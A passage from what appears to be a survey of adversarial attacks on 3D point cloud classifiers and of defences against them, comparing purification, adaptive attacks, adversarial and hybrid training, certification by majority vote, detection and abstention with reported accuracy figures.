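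The amount of noise added gives a rough idea of what purification can change. With the noise settings that PVD, the model behind 3DAdvDiff, uses for chairs, 20 steps add noise with a standard deviation of about 0.06 and shrink the coordinates by 0.2%. That is enough to hide a shift of a few hundredths, but not to turn a low-backed chair into a high-backed one. 3DAdvDiff guides its shape over the last 200 steps, and only about 2% of the guidance, by weight, falls within the last 20, so repeating those 20 would leave most of its effect in place. Zhang and colleagues may use different noise settings, and their four rounds could remove more of it.

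Ada3Diff also uses the same type of network as PVD. If the attacker and the defender train it on the same objects, the two models will learn nearly the same distribution of chair shapes. The defender's model would then probably change very little in a cloud that the attacker's model generated. PointDP has a related weakness. The latent code that guides its restoration comes from the incoming cloud, so it restores a generated chair using a description of that same chair.

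The defender could add more noise, but this can lower accuracy on unattacked clouds. In a test by Zhang and colleagues that used the same amount of noise for every cloud, that accuracy fell from 89.1% to 86.4% when the number of steps rose from 10 to 20. After several hundred steps, the model would generate a largely new object. This might replace an unusual chair with an ordinary one that the classifier recognises, but it might also replace a stool with a chair.

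Purification should work better on generated shapes with faulty local detail. Such detail is probably why PointNet++ fails on AdvGCGAN's chairs, and SOR already corrects many of those errors. NoPain's mixtures lie between classes, so purification might move them towards either class. A mixture that became a clear stool would be easier to classify, but if it became a clear lamp, the classifier would give a confident answer that still counted as an error.

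### Attackers who know the defence

All the results for generative attacks above come from clouds made without the cleaning step in mind, except for general measures such as penalties on stray points. A test of this kind shows how well a defence works as long as the attacker does not expect it. SRS and SOR are standard filters, and the code for DUP-Net is public. An attacker can run their own copies and attack the combination

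f(c(x))

where c is the cleaning step and f the classifier. An attack that takes the defence into account in this way is called adaptive.

*DUP-Net*'s figure of 83.8% did not hold against attacks adapted to the defence. *On Adversarial Robustness of 3D Point Cloud Classification under Adaptive Attacks* (2020) reports that an adaptive version of the optimisation attack succeeded 100% of the time. The upsampler is a neural network, so the attacker can calculate gradients through it and the classifier together. Even the simpler PGD was effective, because the upsampler is sensitive to small shifts.

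A filter like SOR is harder to differentiate because it either keeps a point or deletes it. Attackers get around this with backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA). They run the real cleaning step to get the classifier's output, but replace it with a simpler function when they calculate the gradient. Zhang and colleagues did this for Ada3Diff by assuming the points keep their order during purification, so each cleaned point corresponds to one input point.

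Accuracy with Ada3Diff was 72.8% after 100 steps of this attack, compared with 87.6% under ordinary PGD. In the same comparison, accuracy was 12.6% with SRS, 15.5% with SOR, 22.6% with DUP-Net and 32.0% with IF-Defense. The attack was apparently adapted only to Ada3Diff, so attacks designed for the other four defences might lower their accuracy further.

For PointDP, the adaptive attack made almost no difference. With shifts of up to 0.05, average accuracy over the six classifiers was 77.1%, compared with 78.5% under PGD without knowledge of the defence. Either PointDP is robust or the adaptive attack did not work properly. Sun and colleagues call the adaptive attack the strongest in their tests, but unadapted AdvPC lowered accuracy further on five of the six classifiers. On PointNet, accuracy was 69.7% under AdvPC and 77.1% under the adaptive attack. An attacker who knows more should not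 do worse, so the adaptive attack probably missed PointDP's worst weaknesses. Sun and colleagues ran it on only 128 clouds, which gives a margin of error of about seven percentage points, so some of the differences may be due to chance.

Sun and colleagues acknowledge that PointDP, like almost all purification methods, relies on gradient obfuscation. The random noise makes it hard to calculate which way to move the points, but a change that fools the classifier may still exist. They argue that enough randomness can still be a good defence, and two attacks that estimate gradients only from the system's outputs did not do much better. They offer no mathematical guarantee and do not rule out that a stronger attack could break the method.

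Generative attacks could adapt too. Dai and colleagues would only have to put the cleaning step in front of the target classifier while training AdvGCGAN, which would make every cloud generated afterwards more likely to survive cleaning. For 3DAdvDiff, an attacker could run SOR on the generated clouds and keep those that still mislead the surrogate. The basic version survives SOR in 9.9% of cases on ShapeNet, so 20 independent attempts would yield at least one such cloud 88% of the time. However, attempts on the same object would probably do worse.

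## Defences by training, certification and refusal

Besides cleaning the input, a defender can train the classifier to withstand attacks, prove that small changes to the input cannot alter its answer, or let it refuse to answer. Like the cleaning methods, the training methods and proofs discussed here mostly assume that an attack starts from a real point cloud.

### Training on attacked clouds

Adversarial training adds attack clouds with their correct labels to the training data. In the version that Alonso, Li and Li (2026), in *Beyond Defenses*, use as a baseline, the classifier f learns by minimising

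½ · L(f(x), y) + ½ · L(f(x′), y)

Here x is a real cloud, y is its label, and L is the classification loss. For every batch of training data, PGD attacks the current network in 20 small steps to produce x′. Judging by Alonso and colleagues' speed comparisons, training this way takes four to five times as long as ordinary training.

The formula uses the same label for x and x′. That is safe only because x′ stays close to x, so adversarial training in this form needs a bound.

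A network trained on adversarial examples may resist only the kind of attack used in its training. In *3D-ANC*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned PointNet on clouds made with IFGM. Its accuracy against IFGM rose from 1.6% to 15.1%, but its accuracy against an attack that deletes 200 points fell from 65.0% to 36.3%. Its average accuracy over five attacks fell from 39.5% to 25.3%. But Alonso and colleagues' version of this training raised PointNet's average accuracy over eight attacks from 37.9% to 44.2%.

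*Benchmarking and Analyzing Robust Point Cloud Recognition* (Ji, Wang and colleagues, 2023) introduced hybrid training, which is meant to cover more kinds of attack. It divides the training objects of each class into three equal parts. Each object in the first part gains 200 points, each object in the second loses the 300 points that influence the label most, and PGD shifts the points of each object in the third by up to 0.20 per coordinate. The network then trains on the original clouds and all the altered ones.

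Ji and colleagues tested the result on ModelNet40 with eleven bounded attacks. The attacks could add 100 points, delete 200 or shift coordinates by up to 0.16, so they were weaker than those used in training. The attacker had a separately trained PointNet as a surrogate and didn't know about the defence. PointNet's average accuracy under attack rose from 58% to 74%, and its accuracy on unattacked clouds rose from 87.6% to 88.6%. The gain was largest against PGD, which was part of the training (34.3% to 80.2%). It was smaller against SI-Adv (31.4% to 53.1%) and smaller still against L3A, another attack that shifts points (45.4% to 50.3%).

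The 79.35% average that Ji and colleagues report over eight networks is less reliable. For four of the networks, the accuracies against kNN-Adv and AdvPC match those for IF-Defense to two decimal places, which is unlikely to happen by chance with two different defences. Another of their tables lists 76.26% as hybrid training's accuracy against SI-Adv, but this figure is for hybrid training combined with SOR and surface reconstruction. That combination had the highest overall average, 83.45%.

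### Why hybrid training failed against three surrogates

Dai and Xiao tested 3DAdvDiff on a PointNet with hybrid training. They apparently generated the clouds with an ordinary PointNet as a surrogate and then gave them to the hybrid-trained one. The next table compares the success rates with the averages for undefended networks that the attack had not used as surrogates:

| Data | Surrogates | Average on other undefended networks | PointNet with hybrid training |
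|---|---|---|---|
| ShapeNet | One | 36.6% | 9.4% |
| ShapeNet | Three | 90.1% | 96.1% |
| ModelNet40 | One | 68.2% | 31.5% |
| ModelNet40 | Three | 97.2% | 98.6% |

Dai and Xiao do not explain the jump from 9.4% to 96.1%. The figures are probably not misprints, since the same pattern appears on both datasets, but all four results come from the same team.

The 9.4% probably reflects mostly poor transfer, with the hybrid-trained PointNet behaving much like any other network the attacker has not seen. Clouds made for a single surrogate often rely on its peculiarities, which retraining changes. The stronger version of 3DAdvDiff averages its guidance over three architectures and over random subsamples, so its clouds mislead nearly every network. The low success rates of bounded attacks against hybrid training on ShapeNet, between 1.3% and 2.2%, are also weak evidence for the defence, because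 most of these attacks fail on undefended networks there as well.

The kind of change may also matter. Hybrid training teaches the network to classify familiar objects despite added, missing and slightly displaced points. But a completed chair has more than 1,800 new points that together form a different design, and the training data doesn't prepare the network for that.

Poor shapes could also raise the attack's success rate, but they are probably not the main cause on ShapeNet. After IF-Defense rebuilt the surfaces of the same three-surrogate clouds, an ordinary PointNet gave 77.5% of them their original label, so most probably still had a recognisable shape when the hybrid-trained network misclassified them.

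An attack that uses subsampling with PointNet as the only surrogate would help separate these explanations. In the experiments on chairs, subsampling contributed more to transfer than the extra surrogates did. Testing hybrid training together with SOR and surface reconstruction, as Ji and colleagues recommend, would also be useful because Dai and Xiao tested each defence separately.

### Two newer training methods

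3D-ANC and the method in *Beyond Defenses* both try to make the classifier more robust without training on attacked clouds.

Huang and colleagues start from the observation that PointNet's features for different classes overlap, so a small push can move an object into another class. Their method, 3D-ANC, gives every class a direction in feature space and spreads these directions as far apart as possible. For K classes, the cosine of the angle between any two directions is

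−1 / (K − 1)

Three classes would be 120 degrees apart, and the 40 classes of ModelNet40 are about 91.5 degrees apart.

One loss pulls each object's feature vector towards the direction of its class. The whole set of directions can rotate during training to fit the data, but the angles between them stay the same. After ten rounds of training, Huang and colleagues add a second loss for classes that are easily confused:

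−cos(h, own class mean) + cos(h, nearest other class mean)

where h is the object's feature vector. If a desk has a cosine of 0.7 with the average desk and 0.6 with the average table, the loss is −0.1. Moving its features so that the values become 0.9 and 0.2 lowers the loss to −0.7.

The method by Alonso and colleagues, Manifold-Aligned Point Recognition (MAPR), is based on the idea that a change that barely affects an object's surface should barely affect the classifier's answer. Besides its coordinates, each point gets numbers that describe the local curvature and how the points are spread over neighbourhoods of several sizes. During training, MAPR makes a copy x′ of each cloud with a small random rotation and some noise, and adds the penalty

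D(f(x), f(x′)) / ( ‖Φ(x) − Φ(x′)‖² + ε )

D measures how much the predicted class probabilities differ, Φ stands for the surface descriptions, and ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. The penalty for a given change in the prediction is therefore larger when the surface has hardly changed.

Average accuracy on attacked ModelNet40 clouds rose with both methods:

| Network | Ordinary training | 3D-ANC (five attacks) | Ordinary training | MAPR (eight attacks) |
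|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointNet | 39.5% | 78.8% | 37.9% | 53.1% |
| DGCNN | 27.2% | 80.9% | 45.6% | 65.7% |
| PCT | 47.5% | 77.3% | – | – |
| PointNet++ | – | – | 42.6% | 69.9% |
| CurveNet | – | – | 66.2% | 74.1% |
| PointMLP | – | – | 42.9% | 72.6% |

The two halves of the table are not comparable because the attacks and settings differ. 3D-ANC also slightly raised accuracy on unattacked clouds for all three networks, and MAPR kept it within about a percentage point of the accuracy from ordinary training.

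Neither team tested an unbounded attack. The five attacks on 3D-ANC in the table were IFGM, the point-shifting and point-adding attacks by Xiang and colleagues, point deletion and AdvPC. Huang and colleagues also tried four attacks that try to preserve the shape, including kNN-Adv and SI-Adv. These were harder to resist, and accuracy averaged 63.6% for PointNet and 54.8% for DGCNN. Alonso and colleagues used several versions of PGD and similar gradient attacks, as well as attacks that add or delete 100 points.

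The 3D-ANC results may overstate the method's robustness. The method passes each cloud through SOR before classifying it, but this probably explains only a small part of the gain, since SOR alone raised PointNet's average from 39.5% to 45.6%. Replacing the last layer with the fixed directions accounts for nearly all of PointNet's improvement. The new layer may separate the classes better, but it may also prevent standard attacks from calculating which way to move the points. An attack adapted to the method could distinguish these explanations, but Huang and colleagues do not describe one.

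MAPR's gains are smaller on real scans. On the hardest version of ScanObjectNN, it raised accuracy under attack by an average of 8.8 percentage points, compared with 20.0 on ModelNet40. Even with MAPR, PointNet classified only 6.0% of the clouds correctly under PGD with a per-coordinate limit. After SOR cleaned these scans, PointNet's accuracy was lower with MAPR (31.3%) than with ordinary training (33.8%).

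Both methods might help against some generated shapes. For example, PointNet++ seems to fail on AdvGCGAN's chairs because of small local irregularities, and MAPR penalises sensitivity to such noise. But the penalty applies only to slightly altered copies of training objects, so it seems less likely to help with chairs of a new design.

### Certification by majority vote

A classifier may look robust only because it was tested against weak attacks. Certification avoids this problem by proving that no attack within a stated limit can change the classifier's answer. *PointGuard* (Liu, Jia and Gong, 2021) gives a proof that holds when the attacker alters a limited number of points, however far each one moves.

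PointGuard draws many small random subsamples of a cloud, classifies each one, and outputs the most common label. By default, it uses 10,000 subsamples of 16 points. If an attacker has altered only a few points, most subsamples will contain none of them.

Suppose a chair has 2,048 points and the attacker alters 100. The first point drawn is unaltered with a probability of 1,948/2,048, the second with 1,947/2,047, and so on. The probability that all 16 are unaltered is

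(1,948 / 2,048) · (1,947 / 2,047) · … · (1,933 / 2,033) ≈ 0.45

About 45% of subsamples therefore contain no altered point, and their votes cannot change. The proof must allow for the attacker turning all of the other 55% into votes for "sofa", which would change the prediction even if every subsample of the original chair was classified as "chair". With these settings, PointGuard cannot certify a cloud against 100 modified points. It could certify at most 86, which leaves just over half of the subsamples unaltered.

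Real votes are rarely unanimous, which lowers the limit further. For modified points, PointGuard gives a guarantee if

share of subsamples with an altered point < (p₁ − p₂) / 2

where p₁ is the original cloud's share of votes for the winning label and p₂ the share for the runner-up. The difference is halved because each affected subsample can take a vote from the winner and give it to the runner-up. If 80% of the subsamples say "chair" and 10% say "sofa", the right side is 0.35, and the guarantee covers up to 54 modified points.

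Smaller subsamples would let the defence tolerate more altered points but make the object harder to recognise. To limit this loss of accuracy, Liu and colleagues also train the classifier on subsamples.

Certified accuracy is the share of test clouds that PointGuard labels correctly and certifies against a given number of altered points. On ModelNet40, it was 69.7% for 30 modified points, while an undefended PointNet scored 0% under an actual attack of that size. With up to 100 points deleted, certified accuracy was still 64.3%. Deletion is easier to certify because every subsample of the remaining points is also a subsample of the original cloud, so the attacker cannot create new votes.

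PointGuard estimates the vote shares from a random sample, so its certificate has a chance of being wrong, at most 0.01% per cloud by default. *PointCert* (Zhang, Jia and colleagues, 2023) removes this chance with a deterministic guarantee that can be added to any point cloud classifier. It reports much better results on ModelNet and ScanObjectNN than earlier certified defences. Its guarantee also applies only while the number of added, deleted or modified points stays below a threshold.

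### A certificate for a wrong answer

A certificate guarantees that if the classifier labels a given cloud of a chair correctly, it will also correctly label every version of that cloud with up to 54 modified points. A cloud from AdvGCGAN is not a version of any real chair, so there is no original from which to count changes.

3DAdvDiff keeps 200 points of a real object and adds 1,848 new ones. Fewer than one in 10¹⁶ subsamples of 16 points would come entirely from the original fragment, so the guarantee for the original object does not apply to the completed one.

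The defender can still run PointGuard on the generated cloud. Suppose the cloud shows a chair, but the classifier labels 80% of its subsamples "sofa" and 10% "chair". PointGuard then certifies the label "sofa" against up to 54 modified points. The proof is valid, but it guarantees only that small changes will not correct the mistake. Certified accuracy counts this cloud as an error only if someone supplies its true label.

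The majority vote might correct some of these errors even without a guarantee. Sixteen points contain little local detail, so mistakes caused by small irregularities could disappear, but errors caused by the overall shape would probably remain. Liu and colleagues tested only attacks that alter real clouds, so it is uncertain how the vote would handle generated ones.

### Training on generated shapes

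A defender could train the classifier on unbounded adversarial examples from a generator. Dai and Xiao suggest using 3DAdvDiff this way but do not test the idea.

The time needed to generate adversarial training examples depends on the attack. At 60.8 seconds per example, making one 3DAdvDiff cloud for each of the 31,535 objects in the ShapeNet training set would take about 22 days on the same hardware, or five days with the faster sampler. NoPain would take about 14 minutes, excluding preparation. 3DAdvDiff is also limited to classes with enough data to train a good diffusion model.

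Labels are a bigger problem, because a generated cloud has only the label the user requested, whereas ordinary adversarial training copies the label from the real cloud. If the generator sometimes produces a stool when asked for a chair, the classifier learns to label stools as chairs. People could check the labels, but they would have to check tens of thousands of clouds for training, compared with a few hundred to evaluate an attack. NoPain's mixtures may have no correct label.

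PointCutMix trains a classifier on artificial shapes, made by replacing some of one training object's points with points from another. When Huang and colleagues used it for comparison, it raised DGCNN's average accuracy over the same five attacks from 27.2% to 41.4%, but PointNet's only from 39.5% to 41.2%. These attacks were all bounded, so the results are only indirect evidence about whether such training helps against generated objects.

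Even if training on one generator's output worked, the attacker could repeat AdvGCGAN's second training stage against the improved classifier. Testing only the version of an attack that the defender prepared for is also risky. In the hybrid training results, changing how the attacker computed the guidance was enough to raise the success rate from 9.4% to 96.1%.

### Detecting generated clouds

A defender could try to detect that a cloud came from a generator instead of trying to classify it correctly. This should be easiest for AdvGCGAN, whose chairs fill space quite differently from real ones. Clouds from diffusion models are harder to detect, since PVD's chairs were almost indistinguishable from real ones in the nearest-neighbour test. A trained detector might pick up differences that this simple test misses, and the adversarial guidance may leave traces of its own. But an attacker who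 has a copy of the detector can add it to the attack and keep only clouds that pass.

False alarms are also a problem when attacks are rare. Suppose one in 1,000 uploads to a website is an attack, and the detector catches 95% of attacks and wrongly flags 5% of genuine files. Out of 100,000 uploads, it flags 95 attacks and 4,995 genuine files, so 98% of its alarms are false.

A generated shape is not necessarily an attack, since a designer might create a chair with a generative model and upload it for honest reasons. If an attacker builds a physical copy of a generated shape and puts it beside a road, the LiDAR points are real measurements, so any trace the generator left in the spacing of its points would be gone.

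### Refusing unfamiliar inputs

A classifier that may abstain only has to detect that its prediction is unreliable, not that the input is an attack. The 2018 image contest allowed classifiers to abstain but required them to label at least 80% of ordinary images correctly.

PointGuard already refuses to classify an object when the vote is too close. With 10,000 subsamples, the estimate for each label has a margin of error of roughly two percentage points, so PointGuard refuses if 50% of subsamples are classified as "chair" and 48% as "sofa". But if 80% of the subsamples from a generated chair are classified as "sofa", PointGuard wrongly labels the chair a sofa.

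The defender could be stricter and accept only answers that PointGuard can certify against 30 modified points. On ModelNet40, only 69.7% of genuine test clouds would then get a correct answer, which is too few for the contest's rule. The rest would get a refusal or a wrong answer. The chair with an 80% vote for "sofa" would still pass, because PointGuard certifies stable answers whether or not they are correct.

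Other rules could refuse unfamiliar inputs, such as those whose features lie far from the average features of every class. This might work against NoPain, whose blended shapes are supposed to lie between classes. But some genuine objects lie there too. Huang and colleagues found that desks and tables, and night stands and dressers, can be so similar that even people may struggle to tell them apart. A strict rule would refuse many of these objects.

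Such a rule seems less likely to stop a realistic generated chair. 3DAdvDiff uses a diffusion model trained on ShapeNet, so its chairs resemble the clean digital models on which researchers usually train classifiers. A scan of a real chair, with missing parts and sensor noise, may resemble this training data less than the generated chair does. The rule could then refuse the genuine scan and accept the generated cloud. Training the classifier on real scans would bring genuine inputs closer to its training data, but an attacker could train the generator on scans as well.

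How disruptive a refusal is also depends on the application. A website can send the file to a moderator, and a phone can ask for a passcode, but a self-driving car that cannot classify the object ahead still has to either brake or keep going.
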